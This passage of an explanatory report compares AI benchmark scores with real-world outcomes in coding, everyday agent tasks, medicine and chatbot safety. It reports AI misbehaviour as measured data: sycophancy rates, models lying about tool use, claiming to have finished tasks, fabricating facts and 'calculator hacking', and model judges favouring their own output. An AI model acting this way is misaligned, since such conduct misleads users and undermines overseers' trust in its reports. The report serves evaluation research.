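In all of these benchmarks, a patch counts as good if it passes tests. A maintainer also considers whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and will cause trouble later. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would satisfy a maintainer.

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and said whether they would accept each patch or request changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

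Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

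Maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a patch:

- The patch did not properly solve the problem in the issue.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Some patches that passed every test still did not work, so style was only part of the problem. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

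METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need for it.

| Model | Judged by automatic tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

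GPT-5 ranks second on the automatic tests but level with the weakest model in the maintainers' judgements. The estimates are rough, because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short and METR had to extrapolate. They give some reason to doubt that the ranking carries over to real projects, and much stronger reason to doubt that the absolute score does.

The evidence on whether gains in the test score carry over to acceptance is weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. Both measures improved over time, so at least part of the progress on Verified was real.

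METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit casts doubt on this assumption, because some of Verified's tests reject correct work. But METR checked a small set of patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good patch. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results.

Other limits affect how to interpret the gap. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches. All the agents used the same tools. The newest model was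 Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the gap may be quite different for models from late 2026.

### FrontierCode: maintainers write the criteria

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, cited METR's work when it introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores code by whether a maintainer would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

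Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a lesser mark of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch receives a weighted share of the points for all the criteria. Several of the checks address weaknesses in SWE-bench's tests:

- A language model adjusts the tests to fit the names and wording in the agent's patch, so that a correct fix does not fail because it called a function something else.
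- The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, which shows that they can detect the bug.
- A scope check looks for changes to files or lines that the task did not require.
- A language model judges readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

Before a FrontierCode task is accepted, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad patch, and also writes a good patch that differs from the reference solution to check whether it wrongly fails. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives, meaning bad patches that pass, than SWE-bench Pro.

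One task is to write a function for printing all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, each long warning will be split between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker. Ordinary tests would not catch it, and another maintainer might have let it through. Judging by METR's 68% baseline, any single maintainer's criteria will include some personal judgement.

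When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, describes a harder version that has 43% more blockers and draws its tasks from 55% more repositories. The new criteria emphasise thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both.

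On version 1.1, eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. On version 2.0, the same models scored between 17.7% and 45.5%, with Claude Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second at 42.8%. The order below them changed, with the model SWE-2 dropping from third to sixth. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

Cognition chose the new difficulties partly from its experience with Devin, whose users have to step in when a model misjudges what they want. This is a good way to find weaknesses that matter in practice. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells an agent for the kind of work on which the benchmark shows models falling short. It keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough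 info".

Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any patch that meets FrontierCode's criteria, but they do not report a blind review like METR's, in which maintainers judge passing patches without knowing their scores or who wrote them. Such a review would show whether FrontierCode has closed the gap that METR found.

### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Employers can also test models on their own work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks taken from its own research and operations, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

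An index can hide differences of this kind because it averages over different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example with two slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI's own work probably requires a different mix of skills than its index measures, including some that few benchmarks test.

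Hong found several such weaknesses in models doing research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could bias benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. However, two Claude models performed as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

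The results come from a small set of tasks at one organisation with an unusual kind of work. Another employer might find a smaller gap between the two models, or the opposite order. But the test measures performance on work that someone needed done, and it shows that two models can score the same on a broad index and still differ a good deal in how useful they are to a particular employer.

### ShellBench: everyday requests with added complications

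Most people who use agents are not maintaining software or doing research. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tried to build a hard test that covers everyday requests. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes Vincent Koc as wanting "a good distribution of tasks" with a focus on everyday use.

The starting point was a log of about 10.5 million requests from users of personal AI assistants who had agreed to share them. Developers can also use such logs to forecast how a model will behave after release, but here they determined the subjects of the tasks:

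1. A program sorted the requests into clusters by meaning, and GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters. It judged 233 of the clusters coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each one.
2. Developers turned scenarios into tasks by building a realistic workspace for each, with emails, spreadsheets, receipts and other files. The median task has 188 files. Many contain complications such as outdated records or phishing emails.
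3. An automated review that included trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether each task was fair and suitably difficult. Two senior reviewers then had to approve it independently. The final benchmark has 100 tasks.

Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and take actions. They used three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each, for a total of 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's cost. The lowest score was 18.8%.

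For GPT-6 Astra, pass@3 was 75.1% and pass^3 was 48.8%. If its failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, these would have been about 95% and 24%. Instead, GPT-6 Astra nearly always completes many of the tasks and nearly always fails some others. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam were similarly concentrated. Some of the variation between attempts may also come from the judge.

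Brand and Denain found that an agent's tools could matter as much as its model. But on ShellBench, the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness only 0.36%, partly because the 12 models differed so widely. Among the five best models, the harness explained 16.5% of the variation, and one of them, Muse Wonder Full, scored 9.2 points below its average with Claude Code.

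The strict scoring accounts for much of the difficulty. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and Koc (2026) calls this standard deliberately demanding in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that determined the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name all the files, and they scored zero, the same as an answer that chose a closed restaurant.

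The user had asked for the sources, so leaving them out is a failure, but many people would still find the answer useful. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. When Koc and colleagues rescored the runs without the criteria about sources and outdated information, OpenAI's harness, Codex, moved from fourth place to first.

Some criteria concern safety, such as not disclosing a private appointment in a reply. Agents failed at least one of these in 15.7% of all runs, and in 9.9% of the runs in which they got everything else right, which a test of correctness alone would have passed. But an incomplete answer can also fail a safety criterion. The one agents failed most often in the public tasks requires a plan for picking up a child from school, so an answer that never mentions the pickup fails it.

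GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the models tested, but it also helped write the scenarios, took part in the difficulty check and judged 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual criteria. However, when Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged answers judged repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. First and third place were 1.1 points apart, or about one task in 100, so the order of the top three models means little. The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the work, also maintains one of the five harnesses, although that harness finished only 0.01 points ahead of the next.

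ShellBench covers the range of everyday requests better than a test built from model failures would, but it counts every task equally, however common its subject is in the log. Koc and colleagues could correct this by weighting each task by the size of its cluster. The complications would be harder to correct for, because the developers added them by hand and the published figures do not show how often an ordinary request involves a phishing email or two conflicting versions of a file.

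## Medicine: hard test conversations and results with patients

People ask language models about their health, and clinics have begun to use them to check clinicians' decisions. Researchers have tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a hard medical benchmark, with members of the public, and in clinics. This allows an unusually direct comparison between benchmark scores and results in use.

### HealthBench: a checklist for every conversation

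HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health between a chatbot and either a layperson or a health professional. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI also selected the conversations for difficulty, so even the full benchmark is probably harder than everyday use.

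The model under test replies to the last message in each conversation. Physicians wrote a separate checklist for each one, with criteria such as including a necessary fact or avoiding technical jargon, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. There are 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, TechRound reports. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria apply to the reply, and

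score = (points earned − penalties) / (highest possible points).

As an invented example, suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. A reply earns 10 points for telling the parent to see a doctor today, 6 for asking the baby's age and 4 for using plain language, and loses 8 for suggesting aspirin. A reply that says in plain language to see a doctor today but also suggests aspirin gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30%.

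OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grading agreed with physicians' grading about as well as physicians agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations on which the models of the time did badly. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. OpenAI published these scores in 2025:

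| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 (best at release) | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning (August 2025) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o scored 0.0%, but some of its replies may still have had value, because penalties can cancel out the points a reply earns. The same model scored 88.7% on the criteria that physicians had agreed on.

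OpenAI has published scores for ten of its models from this period, and they rank in the same order on HealthBench and on the Hard subset. There is therefore no sign that filtering on model failure disturbed the rankings here, as it did on Adversarial NLI. This is limited evidence, because the Hard conversations make up a fifth of the full benchmark and all ten models come from one company.

### Longer replies and higher scores

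A long reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion than a short one. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) began to correct for this. OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness, measured how much the score rose with length, and fitted a straight line. For HealthBench Hard the correction is

adjusted score = score − 3.92 × (length − 2,000) / 500,

where length is the average number of characters in a reply. OpenAI also updated its implementation of the benchmark and recomputed the older scores, which probably explains why GPT-5's unadjusted score on the Hard subset is now 41.6% and not 46.2%. The last column below shows HealthBench Professional, a newer test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot.

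| Model | Average length on Hard | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,880 characters | 41.6% | 34.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,049 characters | 41.4% | 25.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,289 characters | 33.8% | 31.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,697 characters | 34.2% | 36.6% | 64.7% |

Correcting scores for response length changes the ranking. GPT-6 Astra is seven points behind GPT-5 before the correction and two points ahead after it, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 go from almost level to nine points apart. Some correction is clearly better than none, since a developer could otherwise raise a model's score just by making its answers longer. But a linear correction penalizes added length at the same rate whether it is a useful warning or padding, so differences of two or three points between models that write at different lengths don't mean much.

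On the adjusted scale, the Hard score rose by less than two points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. The full benchmark score rose only from 57.7% to 58.3%, while the HealthBench Professional score rose by 18.5 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes HealthBench as approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where inconsistencies in the grading hide further progress. If that is right, HealthBench can measure little further improvement in these models, even though scores are still below 60%. It is also possible that newer models have improved little at what the older conversations test.

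OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking the best models, because gains on it have been much better at predicting gains on other tests that OpenAI holds back. This is evidence that the tests agree, but it doesn't show whether patients benefit.

### What OpenAI changed

Physicians who work with OpenAI review its models' replies, identify kinds of failure and write criteria for them, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. OpenAI reported fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs, failed to recommend care or ask for more context, or ignored local conditions. The AI Track's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Health Intelligence for Free Users* notes that the strongest of these claims rest on OpenAI's own evaluations.

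These are sensible things to fix, and a checklist makes them easy to track. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the benchmark. The largest rise in the table of 2025 scores, from GPT-4o's 32.0% to o3's 59.8%, came before HealthBench was public, since OpenAI had released o3 a month earlier. OpenAI may have used drafts of the benchmark internally, but o3 was also a much stronger model in general.

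### When members of the public ask the questions

HealthBench grades one reply to an existing conversation. A real user has to describe the symptoms, make sense of the reply and decide what to do. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this whole exchange, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

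The trial had 1,298 online participants, chosen to represent the adult population of the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as seeing a general practitioner or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios to the models without any human participants. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the main results:

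| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, in part because they didn't know what the models needed. The models sometimes gave misleading answers, and small changes in wording could produce very different advice. Many replies mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart.

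The models failed differently on the two questions. Their scores for identifying a condition fell by about 60 points when people used them, so nearly all of the shortfall arose in the exchange between person and model. Their scores for choosing a course of action fell by only about 12 points, but they had chosen wrongly in almost half of cases on their own. A test of diagnosis alone would have missed this weakness, and what to do next is arguably the more important question for someone at home with a headache.

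Bean and colleagues also found that simulated conversations did not predict the difficulties that real users had. This matters for HealthBench because some of its conversations are synthetic. The benchmark can reward a model for asking a good question, but it can't show whether the user would have understood it or answered correctly.

The trial has limits too. The participants acted out a written scenario instead of describing their own symptoms, which could have made them less careful or less well informed than real patients. All three models are now old. A model that asks for missing information more often, as OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant does, might narrow the gap, but only another trial with people could establish that. Sumant Ranji, quoted in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, similarly argues that the decisive test for such tools is how well they sort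 real patients by urgency, known as triage.

### Photographs missing from the test: eye screening in Thailand

Google had encountered a related problem several years earlier with its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared the system with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess, so the comparison could show how well the system read good photographs but not what would happen when a clinic produced a poor one.

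In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. For example, if a room was too bright or too crowded to take a clear picture, the system could reject the image, and the nurse had to try again or refer a patient whose eyes might be healthy. Reweighting the existing data can't fix this problem, because the data doesn't cover these conditions.

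A later study in the Thai programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on patients as they came in for screening and found it about as accurate as retina specialists. When it reported disease that needed referral, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the specialists. The study still concluded that anyone introducing such a system has to plan for local conditions and working routines.

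### A second check on clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, gives GPT-4o the clinician's notes and Kenyan guidelines at several points in a visit, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision.

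Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. During the main period, from March, the clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

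| Kind of error | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 57% to about 49%.

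Coaching contributed to this result. In February, before Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red warnings unresolved, the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% and not statistically significant. By the end, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% for those who could not see the warnings. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

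Because the physicians judged written records, part of the gain may reflect better notes rather than better care. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where good notes matter most. The physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

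The study also shows that a model grader like the one HealthBench uses can agree with physicians on average and still exaggerate a gain. Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, rate the same kind of records as the physicians. It found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors where physicians had found 12.7%, even though it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another. Clinicians had revised their notes to satisfy another OpenAI model, which Korom and colleagues suggest may have made the notes look better to GPT-4.1.

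Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That gap could easily be chance, since only about 40% of patients answered and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size. Reviews of safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Korom and colleagues judged that one death in each group might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the warnings.

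OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physician raters. Several authors work at OpenAI and others at Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far these interests could have affected the result, but independent replication was clearly desirable.

### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reported a larger test of patient outcomes. Three of the listed authors are from Penda and none is from OpenAI. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned the officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

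Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but 9% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. That range corresponds to anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool is unlikely to have a large benefit but may have a small one.

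The trial confirmed that the tool improved records. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But several specific practices showed no clear difference, including correct use of antibiotics for fever and diagnosis of high blood pressure.

One reason may be that clinicians often did not act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. They had no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike clinicians in the 2025 study. As in the Oxford trial, a model could give a good answer without changing what people did.

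Rare benefits are also hard to detect in a trial of this size. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credited AI Consult with helping to catch a possible heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such a case matters a great deal to the family but barely changes the treatment failure rate among thousands of patients, most of whom recover anyway.

### GPT-4o on the benchmark and in the clinic

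GPT-4o scored 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, yet it helped clinical officers make fewer errors. In the Oxford trial, it identified the right condition in nearly every scenario when tested alone but did not improve the decisions of people who consulted it. The versions tested may have differed, but an absolute score, high or low, is a poor guide to whether a model will help its users. Who supplied the information probably explains much of the difference between the two groups of users. Clinical officers know which symptoms to record, can examine the patient, and have the training to reject bad advice.

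Rankings are less certain, because neither Kenyan study compared models, but Penda's experience suggests that the best model on a benchmark may not be the best one to install. Penda found that speed, which HealthBench does not measure, mattered more than the extra ability of reasoning models, because clinicians cannot easily act on advice that arrives after they have explained the treatment to the patient.

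None of these studies was designed to test whether progress on HealthBench Hard predicts benefit to patients. The Kenyan studies compared care with and without a tool, but testing this would require comparing a weaker model with a stronger one. Penda could do that fairly easily because AI Consult works with any model. It could randomly assign clinicians to versions that look the same and respond equally fast but use models with different Hard scores.

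Measuring errors in such a trial would be practical. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a further fall in treatment errors from 49% to 46%, physicians would have to rate about 4,400 visits per group, plus somewhat more because visits to the same clinician resemble one another. Rare outcomes such as deaths and hospital admissions would be much harder to measure. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference required more than 100,000 patients.

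## Chatbot safety: hard prompts compared with behaviour after release

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how often the model produces content that company policy forbids, such as hateful abuse or advice on committing a crime. After the release, it can examine what the model writes for ChatGPT users. It can therefore compare the model's behaviour on a deliberately hard test with its behaviour in real use, which the medical studies were not designed to do.

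### From a saturated test to hard prompts

OpenAI describes its safety tests in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In its older "standard" test, a model received requests for forbidden content, and its score was the share of replies that a grading model judged to be within the rules. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models scored close to 100%. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, and that a harder set of requests would replace it.

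The new set, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations in several languages drawn from real ChatGPT use, most of them with many rounds of messages. OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models did not yet reply as they should, which is a form of filtering on model failure. Low scores are therefore intended, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

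### Extremism, hate and gore across the system cards

The table shows the share of acceptable replies to these hard prompts in three categories. The first four rows come from OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, which also lists earlier OpenAI models. The last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

| Model | Extremism | Hate | Gore (called "violence" until July) |
|---|---|---|---|
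| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 100% | 80.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 94.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5, April card | 92.5% | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5, July card | 92.5% | 100% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 98.2% | 70.8% |

The extremism scores are consistent with a test of 53 prompts. If the set was that size, four bad replies caused the fall from 100% to 92.5%. A perfect score on so few prompts is weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails 5% of such prompts would have about a 7% chance of passing all 53.

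Most of the change in hate scores after GPT-5.4 came from how they were measured. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's score of 86.8% and found that the "failures" involved requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policies allow such translation. In July, OpenAI merged the hate test with a separate harassment test, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The July card lists the same hate scores for older models as before, so those scores probably come from the unmerged test and can't be compared with the newer ones.

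Gore is the only category in which OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 models did worse than their predecessors. These scores are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, which would mean Sol gave six more bad replies than GPT-5.5. The difference could be due to chance, but the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored only 60.0% and 58.5%. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than Sol on all its safety tests. By then, OpenAI had renamed the measure "safe completion rate".

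### Flattery and self-harm

OpenAI's system cards contain two early comparisons between difficult tests and real use, with opposite results. The first concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree too readily. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke it, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, a reduction of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by roughly the same proportion, 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

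The second comparison used simulated conversations, in which a program plays a difficult user and reacts to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions released in August, reports that acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for the new Sol. The fall was statistically significant, but trials with real users found no increase in bad replies. The test may have exaggerated the problem, or the trials may have been too small to detect a rare one. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two results differed.

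### How Deployment Simulation works

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the hard prompts with a forecast based on ordinary conversations. Their method has five steps:

1. They take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
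2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for the grading model. The share of replies that the grader flags for each misbehaviour becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

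For example, if the grader flags 50 of 200,000 simulated replies for harassment, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. If the grader later flags 50 per 100,000 replies in real use, the forecast was too low by a factor of two.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 misbehaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. They used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. The sample covered only part of real use, because it left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

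The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4 they preregistered their forecasts and statistical tests by filing them publicly in advance. They improved the simulation after the release and filed new forecasts in April, both before looking at the results from real use.

### Forecasting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine kinds of forbidden content had hard-prompt scores, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts in 7. In the other 14, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

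Extremism accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. Every model scored 100% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. The simulation was right all three times, but on very little evidence. For example, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, roughly what the researchers had for each earlier model, that difference is about one reply. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

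Two of the other misses concerned help with violent crime. The hard prompts indicated that GPT-5.1 would be worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 worse than GPT-5.2, but the real rate fell both times. The last miss concerned sexual content, which both methods predicted would become less common with GPT-5.2, but its rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

In five of the 13 cases, only one of the two methods was right, and each time it was the simulation. If both methods had been equally likely to be right in such cases, this would happen about 3% of the time. But the five cases are not independent, since three concern extremism and two concern violent crime. Also, none of the preregistered tests used the cutoff of 1.5. The results favour the simulation but do not show how large its advantage is.

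### Forecasting the rate

To turn a hard-prompt score into a rate, the researchers used the three models before GPT-5.4. For each category they fitted the line

log q = α log x + β,

where x is the share of bad replies on the hard prompts and q is the rate in real use. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation. As a second comparison, they simply assumed that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

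| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Hard prompts | Real rate, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | none | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | none | 65.0 |
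| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | none | 11.0 |

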